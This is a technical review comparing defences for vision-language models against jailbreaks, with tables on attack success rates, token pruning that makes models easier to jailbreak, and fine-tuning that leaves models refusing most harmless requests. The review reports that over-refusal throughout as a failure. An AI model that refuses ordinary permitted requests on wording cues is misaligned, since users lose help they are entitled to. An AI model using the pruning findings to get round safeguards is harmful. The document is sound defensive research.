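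Leaving out data and testing makes fine-tuning look better in this comparison. Each additional hour of GPU time spent on testing or a second attempt at fine-tuning adds 10,000 queries to DTR's break-even point. The developer also has to train again for every new model, and perhaps for every update. But even repeating all of LLaVA-1.5's visual training, which takes 29.3 hours on an H100, would use only as much GPU time as running DTR on 293,000 queries. This last comparison at least uses the same type of GPU for both.

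Whether safety training takes less computing time than a runtime defence depends heavily on which runtime defence is used, as tests on a text-only model show. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) compares defences for Llama-3.1-8B against prompts that contain 64 example exchanges. Two kinds of safety training took 5.5 and 4.2 hours. Among the methods without training, adding one safe example at the end of the prompt took about 0.05 seconds per query, and goal prioritisation took about 7.5 seconds. If the longer training run used one GPU, it would take as much GPU time as adding the safe example to 396,000 queries or using goal prioritisation on 2,640. If it used eight GPUs, both numbers would be eight times higher.

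### Who can use each method

Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a training service run by the model's owner. A customer of such a service would not have the model's original training data to mix into the fine-tuning set, but this may not be a serious obstacle, since ordinary Alpaca examples worked about as well as LLaVA's own data in the VLGuard study.

SafePTR and DTR both need access to hidden states, and DTR also needs gradients, which much of the software for running models quickly doesn't compute. The owner of a closed model can use either method, as can anyone running an open model, but a customer who can only send questions and receive answers cannot. Methods like Immune and CoCA need less access because they change next-token probabilities, but a service that returns only finished text doesn't allow that either.

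Such a customer can still add a safety prompt, replace images with captions, or check inputs and outputs with a separate model. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) calls these off-model defences and notes that they are easy to move between models but may take extra time.

Once a developer releases fine-tuned weights, anyone who downloads them gets the safer model without installing extra software. With SafePTR or DTR, everyone who runs the model has to install the defence and keep it working, but they can also change or remove it without retraining, or apply it only to queries with images. If half the queries to a service were plain text, skipping them would double the number of queries the service could handle before the defence used more computing time than fine-tuning.

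## What fine-tuning costs in refused requests and lost skill

A defence that uses little computing time can still make a model less useful if it causes the model to refuse ordinary requests or do worse at ordinary tasks. The VLGuard paper reported only small losses in usefulness for LLaVA-1.5, as long as the training included ordinary examples. Later tests on newer models showed much larger losses.

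The worst figures come from Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 21% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. It refused 95% after training on VLGuard and 64% after training on Think-in-Safety, a newer dataset. The 4B version refused 27% before fine-tuning, 98% after training on VLGuard and 69% after training on Think-in-Safety.

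| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Original | VLGuard | Think-in-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | 21.0% | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| Safety rating on jailbreaks, out of 100 | 89.3 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| ScienceQA | 91.9 | 5.6 | 39.5 |
| POPE | 87.4 | 19.2 | 63.2 |
| MathVista | 60.0 | 20.1 | 58.9 |
| Average of five skill tests | 78.0 | 16.9 | 52.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the model's safety rating by about eight points. The fine-tuned model refused 95% of the requests in MOSSBench, which is built to trigger refusals, so it would refuse a smaller share of everyday questions. However, the original model answered most of the same MOSSBench requests.

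Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Safety*, built a dataset for models that reason before answering. They took requests from VLGuard and SPA-VL and used one model to describe each image. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, then used the description and a set of safety rules to write out the reasoning behind each answer. Training on the dataset cut LLaVA-CoT's ASR on FigStep from 84.8% to 12.2%, compared with 62.6% after training on VLGuard. But only 977 of the 4,394 examples are harmless requests, so the training mostly teaches caution.

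### Whether the skills were really lost

Some of the skill scores are too low to be explained by lost knowledge. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half right, but the VLGuard version scored 19.2. Guessing would also beat its 5.6 on ScienceQA, which is multiple-choice. The model must often have refused or replied in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

Rong and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They think the model overfitted to the safety data and stopped following the expected answer format, such as putting the final answer in a marked box. The Think-in-Safety version lost 52 points on ScienceQA, which tests school science, but only about one on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about pictures. This fits their explanation, because a loss of skill would probably have lowered both scores.

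The training was also harsher than VLGuard's recipe. Rong and colleagues updated all the language model's weights and made three passes over the data in batches of eight. For VLGuard's roughly 3,000 examples, that comes to about 1,100 updates, compared with fewer than 200 in the original post-hoc training. In their training details, they don't mention using the ordinary examples that VLGuard's recipe adds.

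*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested gentler training with the same two datasets on two other reasoning models, using LoRA instead of updating all the weights and making one and a half passes over the data. The paper's average covers five tests of ordinary skill, and the last column shows it recalculated without VizWiz.

| Model and training data | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused | Skill average | Average without VizWiz |
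|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, original | 16.3% | 61.5 | 66.3 |
| LLaVA-CoT, VLGuard | 86.7% | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-CoT, Think-in-Safety | 61.3% | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| R1-Onevision, original | 3.3% | 63.1 | 68.0 |
| R1-Onevision, VLGuard | 76.8% | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| R1-Onevision, Think-in-Safety | 56.0% | 58.2 | 59.4 |

The five-test average understates the damage because VLGuard training raised the VizWiz score by about 20 points on both models. This is probably because the trained models declined more readily, which often scores well on VizWiz. Without VizWiz, the losses range from 1 to 9 points, which is noticeable but far smaller than the drop from 78 to 17. The refusals were almost as bad as before, so gentler training seems much better at preserving a model's skills than at preventing refusals of harmless requests.

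### Refusals triggered by wording

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen and colleagues trace much of the over-refusal to the wording of the training requests. In VLGuard, for example, many harmful requests begin with "Share", but no harmless ones do. A model can therefore reduce its training loss by refusing any request that begins with "Share", even a harmless one.

To test this, the team reworded VLGuard's harmless test questions to begin with "Share". The original LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 0.4% of them with either wording. Refusals rose from 2.7% to 90.8% for the model with post-hoc VLGuard training, and from 4.5% to 91.8% for the one with mixed training. Blurring the pictures, adding noise or changing the colours made almost no difference, so the models were reacting to the text. Masking the word "Share" lowered the probability of a refusal, which is good evidence that the word itself was responsible.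 The same shortcut weakens protection, because a model that reacts to phrasing can miss the harm in a request.

Opening words can't explain all of the over-refusal, though. The original LLaVA refused 14.7% of the harmless questions in SPA-VL's test set as originally worded, while the post-hoc version refused 60.4% and the mixed version 68.7%. Most questions in SPA-VL's training data open with an ordinary question word, and if the test questions are similar, few contain the cue that VLGuard ties to refusal. The models had probably also learned to avoid sensitive subjects.

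Preference training doesn't stop models from refusing harmless questions either. Chen and colleagues also tested a SPA-VL model trained with PPO on 30,000 comparisons. It refused about 39% of the harmless SPA-VL questions, and nearly 79% when the opening word changed.

### Unlearning harmful answers

Chen and colleagues' remedy is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model. They keep the usual sum of two losses, ℓ_u for harmful requests and γℓ_r for ordinary ones, but ℓ_u no longer uses written refusals, so the model has less opportunity to connect refusals with an opening word.

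They tried two versions of ℓ_u. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's hidden states when it processes harmful material:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\,\big\|M_\theta(x) - c\,v\big\|_2^2$$

Here x is a harmful question joined to a harmful answer, M_θ(x) is the model's hidden states for x in layers 4 to 6, v is a random vector and c is a scaling factor set to 10. Training pulls the hidden states towards a meaningless vector, so the later layers have little information from which to produce a harmful answer.

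Negative preference optimisation (NPO) resembles direct preference optimisation (DPO) without the preferred response:

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

In this study, x is only the harmful question, and β is 0.6. The loss falls as the model's probability for x drops below the original model's. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the loss is about 2.31. When the model's probability is a hundredth of the original's, the loss is about 0.20. Lowering the probability further can reduce the loss by no more than that 0.20, which limits how far this term distorts the model.

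Both methods made vision-language models unstable when the team applied them the way researchers apply them to text-only models. The team therefore built the loss ℓ_r from two parts. The first is the ordinary training loss on harmless examples, and the second penalises drift from the original model on those examples. For RMU, the second part is the squared distance between the new and original models' hidden states.

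The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with all weights trained.

| Measure | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, ASR | 64.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| SPA-VL, ASR | 46.4% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 17.7% |
| VLGuard, harmless refused | 0.4% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Same questions beginning with "Share" | 0.4% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 11.7% | 7.6% |
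| SPA-VL, harmless refused | 14.7% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| VQAv2 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 57.7 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| ScienceQA | 69.5 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 68.0 | 67.7 |

Unlearning gave slightly less protection than ordinary fine-tuning on these tests but avoided nearly all the extra refusals. It lowered scores on the ordinary benchmarks by up to two points. Using only a tenth of the safety data with RMU returned the VQAv2 score to 78.3 but raised the ASR on VLGuard to 7.5%.

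The low refusal rates can be misleading, because unlearned models often stay safe by giving irrelevant answers instead of refusing. On VLGuard's harmful requests, the RMU model refused 4.8% of the time and gave an irrelevant answer 94.0% of the time. The NPO model refused 51.1% of the time and gave an irrelevant answer 46.4% of the time. The over-refusal test counts only refusals, so it would miss an irrelevant answer to a harmless question, which helps the user no more than a refusal does. The benchmark scores suggest that such answers are rare for everyday photographs, but nobody has shown that they are rare for harmless questions about a knife or a protest.

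### Training on the same question with different images

Unlearning avoids the shortcut by removing refusals from training. Wu and colleagues kept the refusals and built a dataset, ContraSafe-VL, in which the shortcut often fails. For example, a question about the best attachments for shooting a group of people from a long distance is innocent if the image shows a camera but alarming if it shows a rifle. If the training data contains both versions, the model can't decide whether to refuse from the text alone.

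Older datasets rarely force a model to use the image in this way. The team asked a vision-language model to rate the safety of questions from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), with and without their images. Adding the image changed the average rating by only 0.16 for SPA-VL and 0.21 for the Safe RLHF-V data. In ContraSafe-VL's pairs, the harmless images raised the average rating by 0.42 and the harmful ones lowered it by 1.33.

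ContraSafe-VL has 53,101 examples, 28,676 harmful and 24,425 harmless. They include 10,115 pairs with identical text, different images and opposite safety labels. For each pair, Qwen3-VL-235B wrote a question that sounded harmless without its image. An image-editing model then changed the image so that the whole request went from harmful to harmless, or the other way round. The researchers edited in both directions because a model might otherwise learn to treat signs of editing as signs of harm. Three other models judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if the majority verdicts differed.

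Every example also has a preferred and a rejected response. Nine vision-language models answered each request, and two reward models scored the answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. The answer with the best weighted score became the preferred response, and a random one of the other eight became the rejected response. For most of the models tested, the weights were 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness.

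Training on these preferences uses two losses. The first is SPA-VL's DPO loss, which compares two responses to the same request. The second, called CoPO, keeps the response fixed and compares two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(y; m, q) - r_\theta(y; m', q)\,]\big)$$

Here y is the preferred response to question q with image m, and m′ is the other image in the pair. r_θ(y; m, q) is the log of the new model's probability for that response divided by the original model's. The team minimises the sum of the two losses, plus a small amount of ordinary supervised loss.

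Suppose y is a refusal, m shows the rifle, m′ shows the camera, and β is 1. If training makes the refusal more likely by the same amount for both images, the difference in r_θ is zero and the CoPO loss stays at log 2, or about 0.69, so uniformly increasing refusals doesn't reduce the loss. If r_θ is 2 for the rifle and −1 for the camera, the difference is 3 and the loss falls to about 0.05.

Before the preference stage, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 of the preferred responses. The safety scores below are the average share of harmless answers on eight benchmarks. MathVision is a test of mathematics with images.

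| Model | Measure | Original | After supervised stage | After full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Safety | 71.49 | 87.14 | 96.89 |
| | MathVision | 19.45 | 18.48 | 17.84 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Safety | 80.84 | 88.98 | 96.93 |
| | MathVision | 38.53 | 36.75 | 41.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Safety | 92.03 | 90.52 | 96.35 |
| | MathVision | 55.17 | 49.79 | 54.32 |

Qwen3-VL-8B was already fairly safe before fine-tuning. The supervised stage lowered its MathVision score by more than five points and made it slightly less safe, probably because it was learning to imitate answers from other models, some of which may have been worse than its own. The preference stage then raised both scores. Preference training on a safety dataset is unlikely to have retaught the model mathematics, so the supervised stage had probably changed how it answered more than its mathematical ability. Over half of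 the final gain in safety came from one benchmark, JailBreakV, where the score rose from 60.0 to 79.6.

The amount of preference data affected over-refusal in an unexpected way. These are the results for Qwen2-VL-7B, with over-refusal averaged over harmless requests from MOSSBench and VLSU, another set of image-text requests:

| Preference examples | Safety score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90 | 4.06% |
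| 5,000 | 91.35 | 5.01% |
| 10,000 | 93.21 | 7.02% |
| 20,000 | 95.85 | 8.86% |
| 30,000 | 96.73 | 8.46% |
| 50,000 | 96.40 | 7.21% |
| Full set | 96.89 | 6.26% |

Over-refusal more than doubled as the training set grew to 20,000 examples and then fell, while safety stayed about the same or improved. The model may first have become more cautious in general, and needed more pairs to learn which images justified the caution. The later fall was only 2.6 points, so some of it may be due to chance. The 1,000-example model also needed much more training than that number suggests, because it had already gone through the supervised stage with 20,000 examples. Its safety score was less than one point higher than after that stage.

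The image pairs seem to have helped. When Wu and colleagues removed them along with the CoPO loss, Qwen2-VL-7B had a worse balance of safety and over-refusal. It also did worse when they kept CoPO but replaced the contrasting image with a random crop of the original, so an arbitrary difference between the two images was not enough.

### How much of the loss comes from the data

To separate the effect of the data from that of the training, Yousaf and colleagues kept the model, the requests and the training settings the same and changed only the answers in Think-in-Safety. They replaced DeepSeek-R1's answers with ones the model itself had written before training. For harmful requests, they guided the model first to identify the harm in its reasoning and then to give a safe final answer. For harmless requests, they let it answer as usual.

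The table shows LLaVA-CoT's refusals on MMSafetyAware, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming words or pictures. In one example, the model receives a picture of a basketball game and has to classify the sentence "Shoot!!" as safe or unsafe. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers refused to reply.

| Answers used for training | Harmless requests refused | ASR |
|---|---|---|
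| None (original model) | 45.1% | 58.1% |
| Its own, without guidance | 48.5% | 51.4% |
| Its own, with both steps of guidance | 57.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's | 82.0% | 2.8% |

Training on unguided answers, which comes closest here to showing the effect of fine-tuning alone, raised refusals by 3.4 points. Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests in its own words added another 9.0 points, and using DeepSeek-R1's answers added 24.5 more. By this measure, fine-tuning itself accounts for about a tenth of the increase in refusals, and the content of the answers accounts for the rest.

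On MOSSBench, however, replacing outside answers with self-written ones removed only about a sixth of the increase in LLaVA-CoT's refusals. Its refusal rate rose from 16.3% to 61.3% with DeepSeek-R1's answers and to 54.3% with its own guided answers. The results for R1-Onevision were similar. *PolicyAlign* (2026) also found that self-written answers help, though it tested a text-only model.

Much of the remaining over-refusal may come from the balance between refusals and ordinary answers in the training data, since Yousaf and colleagues kept Think-in-Safety's heavy majority of harmful requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), removing only the harmless answered examples raised MOSSBench refusals from 24.7% to 91.3%. Balance and correct labels may still not be enough to prevent over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026)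 notes that existing work does little to explain why text-only models trained with correct labels refuse harmless requests.

Rong and colleagues' own method shows that safety training doesn't have to increase refusals at all. It uses about 3,000 requests, mostly from VLGuard and SPA-VL, which GPT-5 relabelled because the original datasets defined safety differently. The model writes eight answers to each request, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

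$$R = I_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.5\,R_{\text{tag}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{behaviour}}\big)$$

I_format is 1 if the answer follows the required structure and 0 otherwise. R_tag rewards correct safety labels for the image, the text and the two together. R_behaviour is 1 only if the model labels the whole request correctly and then refuses or answers accordingly, so refusing a harmless request scores 0.

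After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 20% of MOSSBench requests, compared with 21% before. Its skill average rose from 78.0 to 78.8, and its safety rating reached 99.0. The comparison with VLGuard shows that a developer can train on much the same requests without losing usefulness, although writing eight answers per request takes more computing than copying one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the labels, learning rate and training method also changed.

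Lost skill is harder to attribute to either the data or the training method. Wu and colleagues took a supervised version of Qwen3-VL-8B that scored 49.79 on MathVision and trained it on five preference datasets with the same settings. The final scores ranged from 44.52 to 54.32, so the choice of data could double the loss from supervised training or nearly eliminate it. However, only ContraSafe-VL, which gave the highest score, also used the CoPO loss function. LLaVA-CoT lost 6.5 points after light training on VLGuard, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost 61 after much heavier training on it. The models and tests differ, but the gap is so large that the training method probably matters at least as much as the data for lost skill, whereas the data accounts for most of the over-refusal.

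## What removing tokens does to usefulness and to safety

A token-level defence leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't weaken the model's skills as bad fine-tuning can, but it can remove part of the picture or question that the model needs. Removing tokens can also make a model less safe. Developers already prune visual tokens to speed models up, and *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual pruning methods make LLaVA-1.5 easier to jailbreak. The effect depends on which tokens a method removes, how many, and whether it puts them back.

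### How much SafePTR can remove

By default, SafePTR drops the 10% of tokens furthest from a safety instruction for two layers and then restores them. Chen and colleagues varied that share on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Share dropped | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | FigStep, ASR | MM-Vet | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.3% | 51.0% | 30.3 | 1,504 |
| 2.5% | 43.6% | 39.4% | 32.1 | 1,511 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 31.8 | 1,524 |
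| 10% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 32.3 | 1,538 |
| 40% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 31.1 | 1,402 |
| 80% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 23.6 | 1,318 |

The model stays useful when up to 10% of tokens are removed. At 40%, its MME score is 7% below the undefended model's, although MM-Vet shows no loss. At 80%, MME is down 12% and MM-Vet 22%. Since the attack success rate is already below 2% when 10% of tokens are removed, a developer has little reason to remove enough to make the model less useful.

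Restoring the dropped tokens matters a great deal for usefulness. When the team dropped 10% of the tokens and never restored them, MM-Vet fell from 30.3 to 24.5 and MME fell to 1,428. This hurt MM-Vet almost as much as dropping four fifths of the tokens for two layers and then restoring them. ASR was also slightly higher without restoration, at 3.1% on MM-SafetyBench and 3.8% on FigStep. This supports the team's claim that the tokens return too late to do harm, and restoring them may even make the model slightly better at refusing.

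SafePTR's 19% loss on MM-Vet is surprisingly large given how few tokens it removes. When Wang and colleagues deleted 75% of LLaVA's visual tokens at random, its MM-Vet score fell by only 11%. The difference may arise because SafePTR also drops a tenth of the user's prompt. Losing four tokens from a 40-token question can change its meaning, whereas image tokens for neighbouring patches of sky carry much the same information.

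### How well SafePTR finds the harmful tokens

The sudden fall in ASR when SafePTR drops 5% of tokens instead of 2.5% is further evidence against the claim that less than 1% of tokens cause jailbreaks. For an input of 576 visual and 40 text tokens, the share that the team labelled harmful on MM-SafetyBench is about four tokens. Dropping 2.5%, or about 15 tokens, should nearly always remove those four, but ASR fell sharply only when SafePTR dropped about 31. Most of the protection therefore came from removing tokens that the team's threshold had not marked as harmful.

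One possible explanation is that a weapon or a written phrase covers many patches, and the model may be able to follow the request until most of them are gone. In that case, the harmful share of tokens is well above 1%. Another possibility is that some visual tokens are far from the safety instruction only because they don't resemble any text, which might be why patches of plain background scored so high.

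Neither explanation clearly explains why ASR would fall so abruptly, from 43.6% to 3.3%, but the removal of text tokens might. In a 40-token prompt, dropping 2.5% removes one text token and dropping 5% removes two. MM-SafetyBench reuses stock wording, such as a request to list the steps of an activity shown in the image. If the second token removed is usually a word like "steps", deleting it could disable attacks across much of the benchmark. Pruning the image and the text separately would help test this.

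### Why a defended model can score higher

LLaVA's MME score rises steadily as the share of tokens dropped goes from 0% to 10%, so dropping them may really help a little, perhaps by removing distracting parts of the image. But the gains are small. Two points on MM-Vet equal about four of its 218 questions. Most of the MME gain came from the text-reading subtask, which has 40 questions, so four more correct answers could account for it.

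Part of the gain may also come from SafePTR's safety instruction, which includes a request for accurate answers. In the same tests, AdaShield, which adds an instruction and deletes nothing, raised MME to 1,521, although it lowered MM-Vet to 21.6. Chen and colleagues also chose the 10% setting after comparing results on these same benchmarks, and picking the best of several settings this way usually overstates its performance somewhat.

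Pruning methods that don't target harmful content can produce similar rises. In Wang and colleagues' tests, FasterVLM raised the MM-Vet score from 36.2 to 39.1, and TRIM raised the score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, from 64.6 to 66.9. Both methods made the model less safe. A slightly higher score is therefore weak evidence that the removed tokens were harmful.

### What DTR's tests add

DTR's recommended setting deletes 20% of the visual tokens. Jiang and colleagues chose 20% as a compromise, because deleting more, up to 50%, made answers faster but less useful and hardly changed the attack success rate (ASR).

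Weakening visual tokens can also make a model's descriptions less accurate. In one test, LLaVA-Llama2-7B was asked to describe a picture of a man and a dog in a burning building, with every visual token given the same weight. At a weight of 0.5, the model added a fire extinguisher that wasn't there. At 0.3, it described a man with a remote control in front of a cosy fireplace, and at 0.1, a man with a flaming torch outside a warehouse. The paper presents DTR's individually chosen weights as the solution, but the answer with DTR also mentions a fire extinguisher, which the paper marks as accurate there and as a hallucination at 0.5. The model did get the general scene right with DTR, but this is a single picture.

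Another test shows that removing different tokens can lower ASR in different ways. The researchers ranked the visual tokens by DTR's weights and zeroed the top or bottom 20% or 50%. The model refused more harmful requests without the low-weight tokens. When the high-weight tokens were removed instead, it often gave a harmless answer rather than refusing, presumably because it had lost the content that the request depended on. That loss would also make it struggle with harmless questions about the same picture.

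It is less clear which part of DTR provides the protection. At a tenth of the default learning rate, DTR still reduced ASR on the hardest HADES attack from 56.9% to 22.8%, although four steps at that rate should lower a weight by only about 0.004. Either tiny changes to hundreds of weights are enough, or the deletions contribute more than the 0% to 50% test suggests. ASR also varied with the layer at which DTR operated. It was 27.6% at layer 1, 23.7% at layer 7, 15.9% at layer 14 and 18.1% at layer 28.

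### Pruning for speed

Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested eight methods for reducing the number of visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, plus random deletion. Three (TRIM, FitPrune and SparseVLM) keep the tokens most relevant to the user's text. Three others (HiPrune, PruMerge and FasterVLM) keep the tokens that stand out within the image. The last two, LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini, compress the image into a few new tokens.

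In the table, ASR is the average over MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, and usefulness is the average over MMBench, MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench and ScienceQA. Attention entropy is higher when the model spreads its attention more evenly over the visual tokens.

| Method | Visual tokens removed | ASR | Usefulness | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 | 3.39 |
| Random | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 | 3.20 |
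| TRIM | 75% | 62.3% | 63.8 | 2.31 |
| FitPrune | 75% | 63.1% | 64.3 | 2.21 |
| SparseVLM | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 | 2.64 |
| HiPrune | 75% | 59.8% | 63.3 | 2.79 |
| PruMerge | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 | 2.51 |
| FasterVLM | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 | 2.74 |
| LLaVA-MQT | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 | – |
| LLaVA-Mini | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 | – |

All six selective methods raised the attack success rate by 6 to 9 points, while usefulness fell by at most 3.4 points. A developer who checked only the ordinary benchmarks would have missed the loss of safety. The MM-SafetyBench percentages suggest a sample of about 504 image-text pairs, a tenth of the benchmark. With a sample that small, chance could easily explain the difference between random deletion and no deletion, but it is unlikely to explain six increases of 6 to 9 points.

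The paper's claim that text-guided pruning does the most harm on average holds by only 1.1 percentage points. The average ASR is 62.7% for the three text-guided methods and 61.6% for the three image-based ones. FasterVLM, which doesn't use the text, has the highest ASR of all.

Randomly deleting image tokens has little effect on ASR until few remain. On MM-SafetyBench, ASR was 59.4% for the full image, 60.1% with half the tokens gone and 55.6% with 80% gone. It then fell to 43.7% with 95% gone and 34.9% with 99% gone, when only about six tokens were left. In the team's broader tests, removing more than 95% reduced both ASR and usefulness by about 40%, because the model received too little of the image to follow harmful instructions in it or do much else.

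### Why selective pruning might weaken refusal

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that deleting some tokens gives the others larger shares of attention, because the model gives each token a positive value and divides it by the total so that the shares add up to one. Selective pruning methods mostly delete background, so attention shifts to the objects and writing in the foreground, where an attack usually places its harmful content.

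The team divides the visual tokens into a malicious set M and a harmless set B, and defines the malicious share of attention as

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad S = \sum_{j \in M} e^{q \cdot k_j}, \qquad N = \sum_{m \in B} e^{q \cdot k_m}$$

where q is a vector for the token that is collecting information and each k is the key of a visual token.

As an invented example, suppose 76 of an image's 576 tokens show a weapon and have a value of 2 each, while the other 500 have a value of 1. Then S is 152, N is 500 and ρ is 152/652, or 23%. A selective method that keeps 144 tokens might keep all 76 weapon tokens and 68 others, which raises ρ to 152/220, or 69%. Random deletion would keep about 19 weapon tokens and 125 others, so ρ would be 38/163, still 23%. (The formula leaves out the text, which also takes some of the attention, so the real increase would be smaller.)

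The entropy figures partly fit this explanation. An entropy of 3.39 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about 30 tokens, and TRIM's 2.31 to about 10. All six selective methods have lower entropy than the full model or random deletion. Among those six, however, entropy predicts ASR poorly. FasterVLM has the second-highest entropy and the highest ASR.

In a more direct test, the researchers flattened TRIM's attention over the image by dividing the attention scores by a number called the temperature. As they lowered the temperature from 1.9 back to the normal 1.0, entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and ASR rose from 58% to 65%. This is good evidence that concentrated attention contributes to the problem. ScienceQA accuracy ranged from 60% to 69% during the test, which the paper describes as relatively stable. But TRIM normally scores about 69%, so some of the safety from flatter attention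 may have come from a less capable model.

The team also deliberately removed the foreground or the background. Without the foreground, ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell from 59.4% to 50.0% and ScienceQA accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.3%. Without the background, ASR rose to 65.9% and accuracy was 69.5%. These last two figures match TRIM's results to two decimal places, so this condition may have been TRIM itself rather than a separate experiment.

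More attention to a weapon might help a model detect the danger, so it isn't obvious why it should make the model comply. Wang and colleagues point out that many of these attacks require the model to follow an instruction in the image. Pruning the background may make that instruction easier to follow. On this view, the pruned model becomes less safe partly because it still reads the important parts of a picture well.

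### Compression and pruning that lowered ASR

LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini use learned query vectors, each of which gathers information from across the image, to produce new tokens rather than keep some of the original ones. Removing 99.3% of 576 tokens leaves four, and removing 99.8% leaves one. Wang and colleagues think this method mixes harmful and harmless content so thoroughly that nothing harmful can dominate. They support this with an attention map for a single image, in which LLaVA-Mini's attention is spread much more evenly than TRIM's.

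LLaVA-Mini is the more impressive of the two because its ASR is 22 points below LLaVA-1.5's with no loss of usefulness. LLaVA-MQT lost seven points of usefulness, so poorer vision may explain much of its safety gain. Both models are trained separately, so a developer can't add them to LLaVA-1.5 the way they could add TRIM. Differences in training could also affect how often the models refuse, so compression may not explain all of their safety gains.

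Pruning individual tokens can also improve safety. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how far each visual token lay from the language model's feature space and repeatedly removed the most distant ones at selected layers. They report fewer successful jailbreaks and fewer hallucinations. They removed different tokens from Wang and colleagues, so their title only appears to contradict Wang and colleagues' findings. A method built for speed keeps the tokens that seem most informative, even if they are harmful, while this one removes tokens the language model may not be able to interpret properly.

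Which tokens are kept also affects accuracy, even when the number kept stays the same. In *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), replacing some kept tokens with an equal number of dropped ones corrected some of a compressed model's wrong answers, and well-chosen swaps corrected many more than random ones.

### Repairing pruned models

Wang and colleagues propose a repair called Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP), which works alongside an existing pruning method. Their paper shares four authors with SafePTR's but criticises SafePTR for relying only on a token's distance from a safety instruction. They argue that a token contributes to a jailbreak only if it also receives a lot of attention. SAP therefore gives a visual token v the score

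$$a(v)\left(1 - \frac{v \cdot s}{\|v\|\,\|s\|}\right)$$

where a(v) is the average attention that v receives from the user's text and s is a vector computed in advance from a safety instruction. The part in brackets is SafePTR's distance.

If pruning has left 144 visual tokens, SAP works as follows:

1. It marks the 10 tokens with the highest scores as malicious anchors.
2. It takes about 14 of the deleted tokens at random and swaps them for the 14 kept tokens that the pruning method considered least important. The total stays at 144, so the model remains fast.
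3. While the model writes its answer, SAP takes 60% of the attention away from the 10 anchors and divides it equally among the 14 restored tokens.

The team added SAP to five of the pruning methods. Each cell gives the average without SAP, then with it.

| Pruning method | ASR | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 62.3% → 50.2% | 63.8 → 63.5 |
| HiPrune | 59.8% → 48.6% | 63.3 → 64.3 |
| PruMerge | 61.9% → 44.8% | 61.1 → 61.2 |
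| FasterVLM | 63.2% → 47.6% | 64.3 → 64.0 |
| FitPrune | 63.1% → 48.6% | 64.3 → 62.9 |

SAP brings the ASR below the unpruned model's 54.0%, which more than reverses the damage from pruning. But nearly half of the attacks still work, so SAP can repair pruned models but is a weak defence on its own.

Most of the reduction in ASR comes from moving attention. With TRIM, swapping tokens alone reduced ASR on MM-SafetyBench only from 65.9% to 63.9%. The formula for ρ may explain this small change, because if the 14 tokens that leave are mostly background, replacing them with other background tokens hardly changes N. Moving attention alone reduced ASR to 53.6% but lowered the MMBench score from 66.9 to 63.2. Using both gave an ASR of 52.8% and an MMBench score of 67.3, so the restored tokens seem to matter more for usefulness than for safety.

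SAP can also suppress too much. With 20 anchors instead of 10, the MMBench score fell to 60.3, while ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell by less than one point. With 30, the MMBench score fell to 59.0 and ASR to 47.4%. SAP marks 10 anchors in every picture, including harmless ones, but the team didn't measure how often SAP makes a model refuse harmless requests.

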